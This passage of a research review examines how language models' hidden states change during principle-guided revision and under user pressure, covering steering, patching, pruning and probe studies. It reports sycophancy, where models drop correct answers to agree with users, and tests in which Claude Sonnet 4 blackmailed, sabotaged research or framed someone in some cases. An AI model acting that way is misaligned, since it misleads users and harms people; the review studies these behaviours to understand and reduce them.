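where μ is the steering vector and α sets the strength. In early and middle layers, a positive α mostly made the continuations less toxic and a negative one made them more toxic. In late layers, the effect was weaker and sometimes ran the wrong way.

Lee and colleagues found that pushing a model's hidden states along the toxicity direction can change how toxic its text is, and that a revision instruction is followed by a shift partly along the same direction. This evidence is narrower than their conclusion that steering of this kind is the causal mechanism of self-correction, because they injected the steering vector, not the shift that the instruction had produced. The layers also don't match well. The shift aligned best with steering vectors from middle-to-late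 layers, but injection worked best in early-to-middle ones. Some mismatch is to be expected because they measured the shift only at the end of the network.

A stronger test would be to remove the direction while the model revises. If the revision stayed toxic, the instruction must have worked through that direction. That result seems unlikely, because little changed when Liga and colleagues removed a moral direction from most of their models.

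### How a small shift can change an answer

Liu's group found that hidden states move only a little, and Lee's group found that they move in a direction that can influence the text. These findings are compatible because the effect on the answer depends on how the model uses that direction, as well as on how far the hidden states move.

In an invented example, a final hidden state has length 100, and an instruction adds a push of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.999, so they are almost indistinguishable by that measure. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's output weights, w. Ignoring the rescaling that most models apply first, the push δ changes the choice between "they" and "she" by

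change in log-odds = (w for "they" − w for "she") · δ.

If the difference between the two sets of weights has length 1 and points along the push, the log-odds of "they" over "she" rise by 5. This multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. If "they" had been a tenth as likely as "she", it would now be about 15 times as likely. A push of the same size in a direction that doesn't distinguish the two words would leave the odds unchanged.

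The difference between Mistral's figures of 0.98 and 1.03 also looks less trivial when compared with the spread expected from random directions. The figures correspond to cosine similarities of 0.02 and −0.03, a gap of 0.05. Lee and colleagues point out that the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of values in a hidden state. Mistral 7B has 4,096 values, so the standard deviation is 0.016 and the gap is about three times as large. This is only a rough guide, because real hidden states don't point in random directions.

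Liu and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that these small differences can carry a good deal of information about the answer. They took questions that the model got wrong with one instruction and trained a classifier to predict whether a second instruction would fix the answer. The classifier used only how much the hidden states' similarities to bias differed between the two instructions. It was right in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of bias. Always guessing the more common outcome might also have scored well, depending on how often the second instruction worked.

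In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) added a vector to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state just before the model judged whether an action was acceptable. The vector was about 14% as long as a typical hidden state. For actions that a benchmark had labelled acceptable, it raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.2 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about nine. Vectors in random directions also moved the log-odds, but they had less than half the effect when Shi compared them at a lower strength.

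### What the measured shift may record

Lee's formula averages over the tokens of the finished answers, so the shift it measures could be a result of the revision instead of its cause. The revised answer contains different words, and its hidden states partly represent those words. The steering vector is the difference between non-toxic and toxic text, so the average would probably also have moved towards "non-toxic" if a person had written the cleaner version and the model had only read it.

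A simple check would be to paste both answers into new conversations, without any revision instruction, and compute the same difference. Any remaining alignment would come from the text. A researcher could also measure the hidden state at the last token before the revision begins, after the model has read the instruction. The formula could also be applied to a revision that asks only for a more concise answer, which changes the words but gives the model no reason to change the toxicity.

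The reversed instruction moved the hidden states the opposite way along the toxicity direction, so the shift isn't simply an effect of rewriting. But one instruction also made the texts more toxic and the other made them less toxic, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the words it produced.

A revision request also combines two instructions, to look at the answer again and to apply the principle. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) studied only the first in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They gave two small models arithmetic problems with faulty working from another source and added a single word or symbol at the end. With "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B got 36.0% right and Gemma3-4B 58.7%. With the neutral symbol "#", they got 28.1% and 32.7%, and with "Answer", 3.7% and 15.7%. Chang, Lee and Wu then computed a steering vector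 between the words that prompt a fresh look and those that prompt an immediate answer, and searched the vocabulary for other words with a similar effect on the hidden states. With one of these, "Oops", Gemma got 70.3% right.

Steering along a direction in the hidden states could strengthen or suppress reflection, and suppressing it was easier. The direction may represent something simpler than reflection, because "Answer" also prompts the model to stop calculating. Even so, the study suggests that experiments on hidden states need a bare request to rewrite as a control, just as experiments on answers do.

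A single probe can also miss changes that matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how two models represent moral foundations, the kinds of moral concern that some psychologists distinguish, such as care and fairness. It reports that the models represent these concerns across many layers with partly separate features, and that steering along them shifts the models' outputs predictably. A principle could strengthen a fairness feature while barely changing a general measure of bias built from ten biased sentences. The superficial hypothesis would then rest on a probe that was too insensitive to detect the change.

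All the models in this dispute are small, with at most 8 billion parameters where their sizes are known. Size could matter, since McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovered from steering in the middle of an answer, which smaller models almost never did. Nobody has measured Lee's shift in a current frontier model.

### Following an instruction and accepting a principle

Instruction-following explains the shifts towards and away from non-toxic text better than a change in the model's values does. If the shift towards non-toxic text showed that the model had accepted the value of respectful speech, the opposite shift would have to show that it had accepted the value of hate speech a moment later. Instruction-following also fits the immediate reversals in the convergence experiments and the finding by Ganguli and colleagues that one model would follow two conflicting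 standards for choosing pronouns.

The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical in Lee's experiments. The request for respectful text worked even without the list of things to leave out, but the request for toxic text was fully effective only when it explicitly demanded hate speech, attacks or profanity. So the models had some tendency towards politeness, presumably from training, that a mild instruction did not overcome. A tendency that resists contrary instructions is closer to what people mean by holding a value, but this one gave way as soon as the instruction became more forceful.

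Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) turned this flexibility into a control method. They found pairs of directions in the hidden states that separate utilitarian answers from deontological ones, which are based on duties and rules. Their method makes the smallest change to the hidden states that gives the two frameworks the weights a user has chosen. It worked on real-life moral dilemmas and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The model's answer after this change reflects the user's preference, so it is very little evidence of any preference the model may have.

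An experimenter could test whether a model understands the principle or merely complies with it by giving an instruction that uses the principle's words but contradicts its meaning. For example, the employer choosing between Ruth and Dan might write, "Avoid stereotypes by never mentioning age, and prefer whoever left school most recently." A model that represents what the principle forbids should object, and its hidden states should be closer to those for an openly discriminatory request, whereas a model that tracks the phrase "avoid stereotypes" would treat the instruction like any other request for fairness.

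### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi's study comes closest to testing whether hidden states differ between kinds of moral reasoning. Shi prompts the model with the same sort of everyday scenario in two ways. One prompt states a rule, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, followed by a question about whether the action is acceptable given that rule. The other contains an instruction to consider the outcomes and the effects on the people involved. Half of the actions in each version are acceptable, so a researcher can look separately for a direction that tracks the framing and one that tracks the verdict.

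Shi found both a framing direction and a verdict direction in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen, positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict, while positions along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Part of this separation follows from the balanced design, in which a direction that tracks one factor almost perfectly can track the other only weakly. But the result is still evidence that the models don't represent framing and verdict on a single scale from lenient to strict.

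The framing direction may have more to do with wording than with reasoning. On questions from the benchmarks used for training, a probe told the two framings apart every time. Shi then wrote 32 new questions with different phrasing and compared the probe with simpler methods that look only at the words:

| Method of telling the framings apart | Benchmark questions | New phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
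| A hand-made list of keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Trained on single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Trained on single words and word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Trained on hidden states | 100% | 59.4% |

The probe on the hidden states scored higher than the trained word counts but lower than the list of keywords. The score of 59.4% is 19 questions out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. In another test, Shi held out one benchmark at a time. The probe got at least 90% right on three of them but only 51.7% on the fourth, where both versions of a question start with the same words.

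The framing direction also did not predict how the model reasons on neutral prompts, which suggest no framing. Its correlation with the style of reasoning the model chose was −0.06. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed, and rejects the stronger claim that they have adopted moral theories.

In ten pairs of questions, a rule conflicted with the consequences, so the correct verdict depended on which one the question asked about. When Shi steered Qwen along the framing direction, three of the ten verdicts changed under the rule framing, raising the score from four to seven. None changed under the consequence framing, where the score stayed at eight. Shi takes this as evidence against a general push towards "acceptable", but the numbers are too small to support that. If changes were equally likely under either framing, all three would fall under the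 rule framing about one time in ten. Steering in this direction also made "acceptable" more likely on all four kinds of benchmark question, as a general push would.

Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the models' judgments, so the models must be able to make those judgments without those directions. A probe on Qwen's hidden states recovered the benchmark's verdict for every test question, but Qwen's own verdicts were right only 61.3% of the time, or 65.0% with steering.

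A test of moral reasoning during revision could build on this design. It would need some first answers that already comply with the principle and some that break it. It would state the principle in several ways that share no keywords, and include cases in which a rule and the consequences support different verdicts, such as a lie that spares someone pain. The experimenter would read the hidden states before the revision begins and check whether they predict the new verdict better than a list of keywords does. Patching those states into a run without the principle should produce the same pattern of kept and changed answers, and deleting them from the original run should remove that pattern.

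## What pressure changes in the model's hidden states

When a user objects and a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the right answer may still be present in its hidden states while it writes the wrong one. Or the user's message may change the computation so early that the model never arrives at the right answer a second time. The reply can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have read and patched the hidden states of models under pressure, mostly small open models answering factual questions.

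### How an opinion changes the late layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models four-option exam questions in two versions. One contained only the question and an instruction to reply with a letter. The other added a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option picked at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions on which a model would have made the same mistake without the opinion. Because the opinion came with the question, the models had no earlier answer to revise.

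The researchers then compared the two runs layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. This gives each option x a score l(x), which they rescaled:

decision score of x = (l(x) − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score).

In the first ten layers, the right option and the user's option scored about the same, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between about layers 16 and 19, the right option began to score higher in the run without the opinion, while the user's option began to score higher in the run with it. The right option never had a strong lead when the opinion was present, so "overridden" is slightly misleading. The logit lens gives no sign that the model first settled on the right answer and then dropped it.

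To measure how far the two runs had diverged overall, Wang and colleagues computed

KL divergence = sum over tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the logit lens gives token t in the plain run and the opinion run. The divergence stayed near zero until the final layers and then rose sharply. They interpret this as a second stage, in which a deeper change in the model's representations consolidates the new preference. But they computed the divergence from predicted tokens, and these predictions generally become sharper towards the output. The late rise could be the same shift becoming easier to see.

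Finally, they patched hidden states in both directions. Copying them from the plain run into the opinion run cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying them the other way raised it to 47%. The copied states therefore carry much of the opinion's effect. The result is weaker evidence of where that effect starts, because the patching used layer 32, the last layer, and nearly everything that determines the answer passes through it. The paper puts Llama's peak divergence at around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another.

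### The heads that carry a stated opinion

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. In the paper's example, the right answer is D, helium, and the user believes it is B, hydrogen.

A third version of each question contains no opinion but swaps the labels B and D. The model correctly answers B, which now stands for helium. The version with a user's opinion also moves the answer from D to B, so comparing the two separates the parts of the model that process the opinion from those that look up answers in general.

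The researchers patched the last token's hidden state from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (d after patching − d before patching) ÷ (d in the plain run − d before patching),

where d is the model's score for D minus its score for B. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17. Patches into the opinion run began to work around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model looked up an answer.

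Next they patched attention heads one by one and found two groups. Early "opinion heads" affected the answer only when the user had stated an opinion, while later "answer retrieval heads" affected it in both versions. Patching four opinion heads in Llama cut the share of questions on which it adopted the user's answer from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads cut the share to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

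The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads stayed in the top ten when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it or its letter. But when the researchers copied an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original user's answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did. A pointer to "the option the user means" would do little to identify that answer in a conversation with different options.

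*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a similar last step, in which a few decision heads copy whichever option they attend to. It found that persuasion works largely by changing which option that is. Chen and colleagues' probes found the right answer in the retrieval heads in the plain run and the user's answer there in the opinion run. This evidence suggests that a stated opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than making it suppress a right answer it has already retrieved.

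Seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base model, before training for conversation. Their effect more than doubled after that training, while the effect of the retrieval heads stayed the same.

### Pushback without another answer

Chen and colleagues then replaced the user's opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This changed which heads mattered. When the user rejected the first answer and proposed another, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were also among the original opinion heads. When the user only expressed doubt, four of the ten were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the heads' effects in those two settings correlated at 0.27. Mistral showed the same pattern. Gemma changed its answer in response to doubt alone too rarely to test, with only 12 usable examples.

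Some attention heads promoted the wrong answer only after this kind of doubt. Probes could recover the original correct answer from several of these heads, so the researchers conclude that the heads suppress it. In this case, the first answer is still encoded inside the model when it gives the wrong one.

A probe might find it for a simpler reason, though. The first answer is in the transcript, and in this experiment it was always right, so the heads could be copying what the model said earlier, whether or not it was true. Repeating the test with wrong first answers would show whether they are. The patching results still matter, because restoring these heads' earlier output moved Llama back towards its first answer. But that would also happen if the heads suppressed any earlier answer that a user questions.

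Earlier work found attention heads tied to pushback but did not establish whether they carry the user's pressure or only output the resulting answer. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) located heads that contributed to the model giving way after a challenge. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads most predictive of giving way in Gemma-3 attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue.

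Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also argue that sycophancy has several mechanisms. They compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the models' replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the three kinds were perfectly separable in the hidden states from layer 14 onward. But hidden states also reflect the prompts, so part of that separation may come from differences in what the user wrote.

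### Sycophancy as too much weight on the context

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), question whether sycophancy depends on the claim coming from a user. A useful model has to revise its answers when a textbook or a search result contradicts them. In their account, factual sycophancy happens when the same process gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

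Two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) were tested on questions that each model answered correctly. A sentence in the prompt endorsed a wrong option and attributed it to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. Credible sources changed more answers than the user did, and the user had more influence than an anonymous third party. A source's influence grew with its stated accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

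Another test varied who would see the answer. The user's claim had about the same effect when the models were told that only a factual grader would read the reply. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood this and could act on it. These results help separate the updating account from the idea that models agree in order to win approval:

| Test | If models seek the user's approval | If models overweight the context | Result |
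| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute the claim to someone else | Weaker effect | Stronger effect for better sources | Credible sources had more effect than the user |
| Hide the answer from the user | Weaker effect | Same effect | About the same effect |
| Remove weights that support giving way | Good corrections survive | Good corrections suffer too | Good corrections suffered |

The second test doesn't rule out approval as the source of the excess weight, because training on human approval could have left a habit of agreeing no matter who is watching. Wang and colleagues' late shift could occur under either account, so it doesn't decide between them. The models they tested barely responded when users claimed expertise, which seems to conflict with the effect of credible sources. But those models were older and smaller, and models may give less weight to a user's own credentials than to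 an independent source.

For the third test, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases in which a small model gave way to a user and estimated how much each weight w contributed:

pruning score of w = average of −w × (∂ℓ/∂w).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic answer, which is high when that answer is unlikely, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast that loss changes with w. A high score means that setting w to zero should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They protected weights that ordinary answers depend on and set 1,000 of the rest (about one in ten million) to zero. Random weights of similar size and location served as a control.

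On questions like those used to choose the weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 37.5% of the time after pruning, down from 57.4%. Random pruning left the rate at 57.4%, and targeted pruning left most general abilities close to their original level. But the pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources, which had played no part in selecting the weights. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds in its own direction:

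| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after pruning | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 38.8% of Llama's 1,000 weights and 30.2% of Qwen's were also in the first set. A selection based on plain factual recall overlapped with the first set by about 1%. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 85% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, so the two processes use some of the same weights but not all.

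The table also shows that pruning Llama reduced the effect of a user's wrong assertion by 35% but that of a user's doubt by only 11%, although half of the cases used to choose which weights to prune involved doubt. This fits the tracing study by Chen and colleagues, which found that Llama handles the two with largely different heads. In Qwen, which they did not trace, the reductions were 42% and 39%, so the split may not hold for every model.

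Pruning had little effect on moral verdicts. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models that had judged someone not at fault reversed that judgment when a user pressed them. Pruning lowered the rate from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen, while random pruning gave 34% and 53%. The cause of these moral reversals may therefore be mostly separate from how the models handle factual claims.

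### Whether the model registers the error

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) takes the opposite view of factual sycophancy. In twelve open models, the same few attention heads signalled that a statement was wrong, whether the model assessed it alone or a user pressed for agreement. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy at about 70%.

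The model gave in more without the heads, so their signal must normally help it resist. This is good evidence that some of the model's knowledge remains active under pressure, but it doesn't establish that the signal was at full strength when the intact model agreed with the user. Chen and colleagues note that Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct and incorrect opinions, so the heads probably track truth more than the user's view. Both findings could then be true, with some heads marking the claim as false and others directing the lookup towards it.

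The updating account can also explain this, since a person who trusts a textbook over their own memory still has that memory. Measuring the strength of the "wrong" signal when a false claim comes from a trusted source would distinguish the two views. The signal should stay strong if models agree despite representing the claim as wrong, but weaken with the source's credibility if they have updated.

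Pandey found that the heads at the same positions write in an unrelated direction when the question is a matter of opinion. For moral verdicts, the model may have no comparable signal that the user is wrong.

### Predicting a change of answer

If pressure changes a model's hidden states before it replies, a probe might predict from them whether the answer will change. He, Ramachandran and colleagues tested this in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (November 2025), using Gemma 3 4B and multiple-choice mathematics problems. They repeated a short follow-up over nine turns, took the last token's hidden state at each turn, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the next answer would differ.

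The researchers used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would score 0.50, and tested the probe on the fifth of the data not used to train it. With "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and stayed there. With "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 and then varied between 0.51 and 0.55. They left out "Are you sure?" because it produced too few changes. The paper calls these numbers accuracy in its method and predicted probabilities in its results, and it gives no error bars.

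A signal that is complete by layer 3 is suspicious because the model has processed little of the problem by then. The probe might be picking up something simple, such as the letter of the previous answer or how many times the user has asked. A model that has already switched back and forth is likely to switch again. If turns from the same conversation appeared in both training and test data, the probe could also have learned to recognise unstable questions. The missing control is a predictor given only the turn number and the earlier answers.

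*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) includes a control of this sort for reasoning models. Its probes read the hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning and predict

log(P(right answer) ÷ P(user's answer)).

They explained 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Predictions of sycophancy based on whether the text mentioned the user were right only 50 to 56% of the time. That rules out mentions of the user as the cue, but a sentence such as "so B looks more plausible" would reveal the model's leaning without mentioning anyone.

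Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of pressure. Shapira and colleagues trained one to recognise sycophantic answers after a user suggested a wrong option. It was 99.4% accurate on new questions of that kind, but 50.8% accurate when the user objected after the model's answer. It still ranked a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one about 79% of the time, so it picked up some of the signal, but its cutoff for classifying an answer as sycophantic was almost useless without recalibration.

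### Why a readable answer is not proof of belief

If a probe recovers the old answer after a model has given in to pressure, the model may be representing that answer without endorsing it, as it can with offensive text that it is revising. The old answer is still in the context, and the model may need to represent it just to apologise for it.

The probe's direction can also change its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. For a set of questions they computed

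margin = sum of (probe score of the true answer − probe score of the false answer).

A positive margin means the probe scores the true answers higher. A few exchanges after a user declared "opposite day", the margin turned negative, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The researchers then retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples to make it robust to this reversal. It still reversed on questions about the model's consciousness during a long conversation on that subject, while its readings on basic science hardly changed.

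Replaying a conversation that another model had written had a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role the conversation implies, and that its representation of "factual" changes with the role. So neither a low nor a high reading for the old answer proves whether the model has changed its mind. The same difficulty applies to Tran's frozen probe, which seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept.

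Asking the model directly about an earlier choice has a related problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out that the question adds text to the context and can change the answer. The reply shows what the model favours after the question, which may differ from what it favoured before.

The evidence that the model still believes its old answer would be stronger if the model still used that answer after giving way. Researchers could test this by giving it a new problem whose solution depends on the disputed fact. If the model solves the problem using its old answer, and patching out the trace of that answer changes the solution, the trace is more than a record of what the model said.

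### Comparing a principle with a user's opinion

The same methods could show whether a principle works like an opinion, like bare doubt, or in some other way. An experimenter would start from identical transcripts in which the model has recommended Dan, and add one of four messages before asking the model to answer again.

| Message | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| "Please consider the question again." | Only a request |
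| "I don't think that's right." | Disapproval |
| "I think you should choose Ruth." | A particular answer |
| "Avoid stereotypes." | A rule, which may hint at an answer |

The experimenter would first use the second and third messages to locate the heads that matter for the opinion and for the doubt. They would then run the principle and replace those heads' outputs with the ones from the neutral request. If replacing the opinion heads cancels the change, the principle was working mainly as a hint about which answer to give. If replacing the doubt heads cancels it, disapproval was enough to cause the change. If neither does, the principle's content becomes a more plausible cause. As in tests that look only at answers, some transcripts should begin with a recommendation that already complies with the principle.

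None of these studies ran that comparison. Shapira and colleagues came closest by adding a principle to prompts in which a user pressed for a wrong answer. One version told the model to consider whether a user's claim "is actually correct before agreeing". This cut the rate at which Llama gave in to the user from 57.4% to 21.8%, but Qwen's rate fell only from 51.3% to 48.3%. The test measured answers, not hidden states, and it tested the principle and the user's opinion together rather than separately. The instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on ordinary exam questions where no user had expressed a view.

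## Whether the change lasts beyond the revised answer

While a revised answer stays in the context, it can affect what the model writes later in the same conversation, including its answers to related questions. If someone trains a model on the revision, it can also affect new conversations.

A brief literature search found no study that tests whether a verdict revised under a principle carries over to paraphrased or analogous cases. The closest evidence comes from factual answers that users disputed and from answers that researchers wrote on the model's behalf.

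### Later turns of the same conversation

A model that gives in to a user may return to its original answer one turn later. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested this in *Knowledge After Collapse*, using factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A scripted user contradicted the right answer up to four times, with growing insistence, until the model explicitly adopted a particular wrong answer. The researchers then saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways. The last three columns give shares of the cases in which the model had adopted the wrong answer.

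| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Right when asked again | Right in a new conversation | Right on a new wording after five neutral exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% | 64.8% |

Llama and the DeepSeek model gave way about equally often, but the DeepSeek model recovered every time and Llama almost never did, a difference that a flip rate doesn't measure.

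The wording of the final question varied between the columns, so the researchers repeated the comparison with one fixed wording on 46 of Llama's cases. Llama was right in 16 cases with the whole conversation in its context, and in 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The difference was not statistically reliable for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the researchers deleted the user's pressure but kept Llama's original right answer, Llama was right in only 23 cases. The final question included an instruction to disregard any prior claims, which may have led Llama to disregard its own earlier answer.

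When models failed to recover the right answer, they refused or hedged more often than they repeated the false one. Across five models, 126 continuations with the full conversation produced 68 right answers, 36 refusals or hedges, 20 repetitions of the false answer and 2 other errors. A study of ethical revision would need similar categories, since a model that has switched from Dan to Ruth might later return to Dan or decline to choose.

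A critique can also affect how a model represents other questions on the same topic. Lampinen and colleagues used a conversation about chakras that had shifted their probe's readings of the model's hidden states towards false answers on that topic. They then added an exchange in which the user asked for a review of the whole conversation and the model's reply described its earlier responses as misleading. The readings moved substantially back towards the correct answers, but not completely. This result comes from a single conversation and concerns only hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the model's later answers would have improved.

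### Related questions

If a revised verdict influences the next answer, the principle may have nothing to do with it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The measure was

coupling = log-odds of "yes" to the second question after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after "No".

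A positive coupling means that the first answer makes a matching second answer more likely. The experiment covered 120 subjects and 22 open models. Removing a single direction from the hidden states left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. So one fairly simple signal carries much of the influence of an earlier yes or no.

Armstrong supplied the first answer, so the model had not reasoned its way to it. A test of carry-over therefore needs the control with the same revised verdict but no principle. Armstrong's paired questions always shared a subject, so it is unclear whether the first answer's influence would extend further, for instance to two new job applicants.

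Consistency across cases is not enough to show good judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging which of its arguments were better. They conclude that training can make a model's verdicts more consistent under reordering without improving its moral judgment. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test that converts a model's answers to closely related dilemmas into logical statements to check whether it applies one moral framework throughout. Running such a test before and after a revision would show whether the model had changed the rule it applies or only one verdict.

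### How revisions enter the weights

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained a model on revised answers so that it would give answers of that kind on the first attempt. Training of this sort, called fine-tuning, adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −sum over tokens of log p(token | user's prompt, earlier tokens of the revised answer).

In the wifi example, the model therefore trains on the question and the refusal, without the first answer, the principle or the critique.

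The researchers had 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. Each prompt had four rounds of revision, and the researchers trained on all of the resulting revisions, about 731,000 in total. To keep the model useful, they added two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 harmless requests. They started from a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, instead of the helpful model that had written the revisions.

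Human raters compared the model trained on revised answers with other models in open-ended conversations. It was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was less helpful than two models trained on human feedback, one for helpfulness alone and the other for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more harmless than the first of these but less harmless than the second. Constitutional AI's best harmlessness results came after a further stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers against a principle and reinforcement learning favoured the better ones, so the finished system's behaviour doesn't show what the revisions achieved alone.

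The training data still contains some reasons when the critiques are left out. The wifi refusal includes the privacy argument, so the model can learn to give that explanation too. But the loss only measures how well the model predicts the text, so it would be just as low for a model that decides to refuse first and adds the explanation because such refusals usually contain one.

### Training on answers and training on reasons

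In Reflect-Reasoning (November 2026), Bell and colleagues keep the critique in the training text. Their models first learn to imitate complete examples of drafting, critique and revision, most of which GPT-4.1 wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards drafts that are better than the untrained model's answer and revisions that improve on the draft. Each example comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool, so a model can't succeed by learning one fixed set.

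The researchers also trained a copy of OLMo-3-7B with Constitutional AI. When both models had the principles in their prompts, Reflect-Reasoning had a win rate against this model of 77.1% on principles absent from its training, 72.4% on medical ones and 59.0% on financial ones. Reflect-Reasoning seems to have learned a procedure that works with new rules, but some of its advantage may come from the extra attempt, since the Constitutional AI model answered straight away.

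Training also made the models revise more often, in over 90% of cases. To measure the quality of revisions separately from their frequency, Bell and colleagues looked at cases where both the trained model and a version that was only prompted revised their answers. The trained Tulu-3-8B still won 82.9% of these comparisons, but the two trained OLMo models won only 55.0% and 58.6%, which could be due to chance. The rewards did not depend on whether the critique had produced the revision, and the researchers acknowledge that the written reasoning may be unfaithful.

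*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares training data in which the model takes the same kind of action but explains it differently. The tests tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases, and still did in 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts also resisted every time, but it discussed its values more, and the rate after training on them was about 3%.

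In a third dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote an answer, reviewed it against the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution (the company's published account of how Claude should behave) and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten answers lowered the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. In the tests, the model was an agent acting for itself, so the effect of the revisions extended well beyond the advice conversations in the training data.

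This is the strongest evidence that revising against principles can have lasting effects. But the comparison removed the whole rewriting step, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the constitution and how much from a second attempt. Having Claude rewrite its answers without the constitution would separate the two. "Reasons" here means the explanation the user sees, because the training data contained no separate written reasoning.

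In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed them to a preference for affordable things, the other's to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same answers about cheese. The first copy went on to favour affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions. The cheese answers alone could not have produced this difference, because they were the same for both copies.

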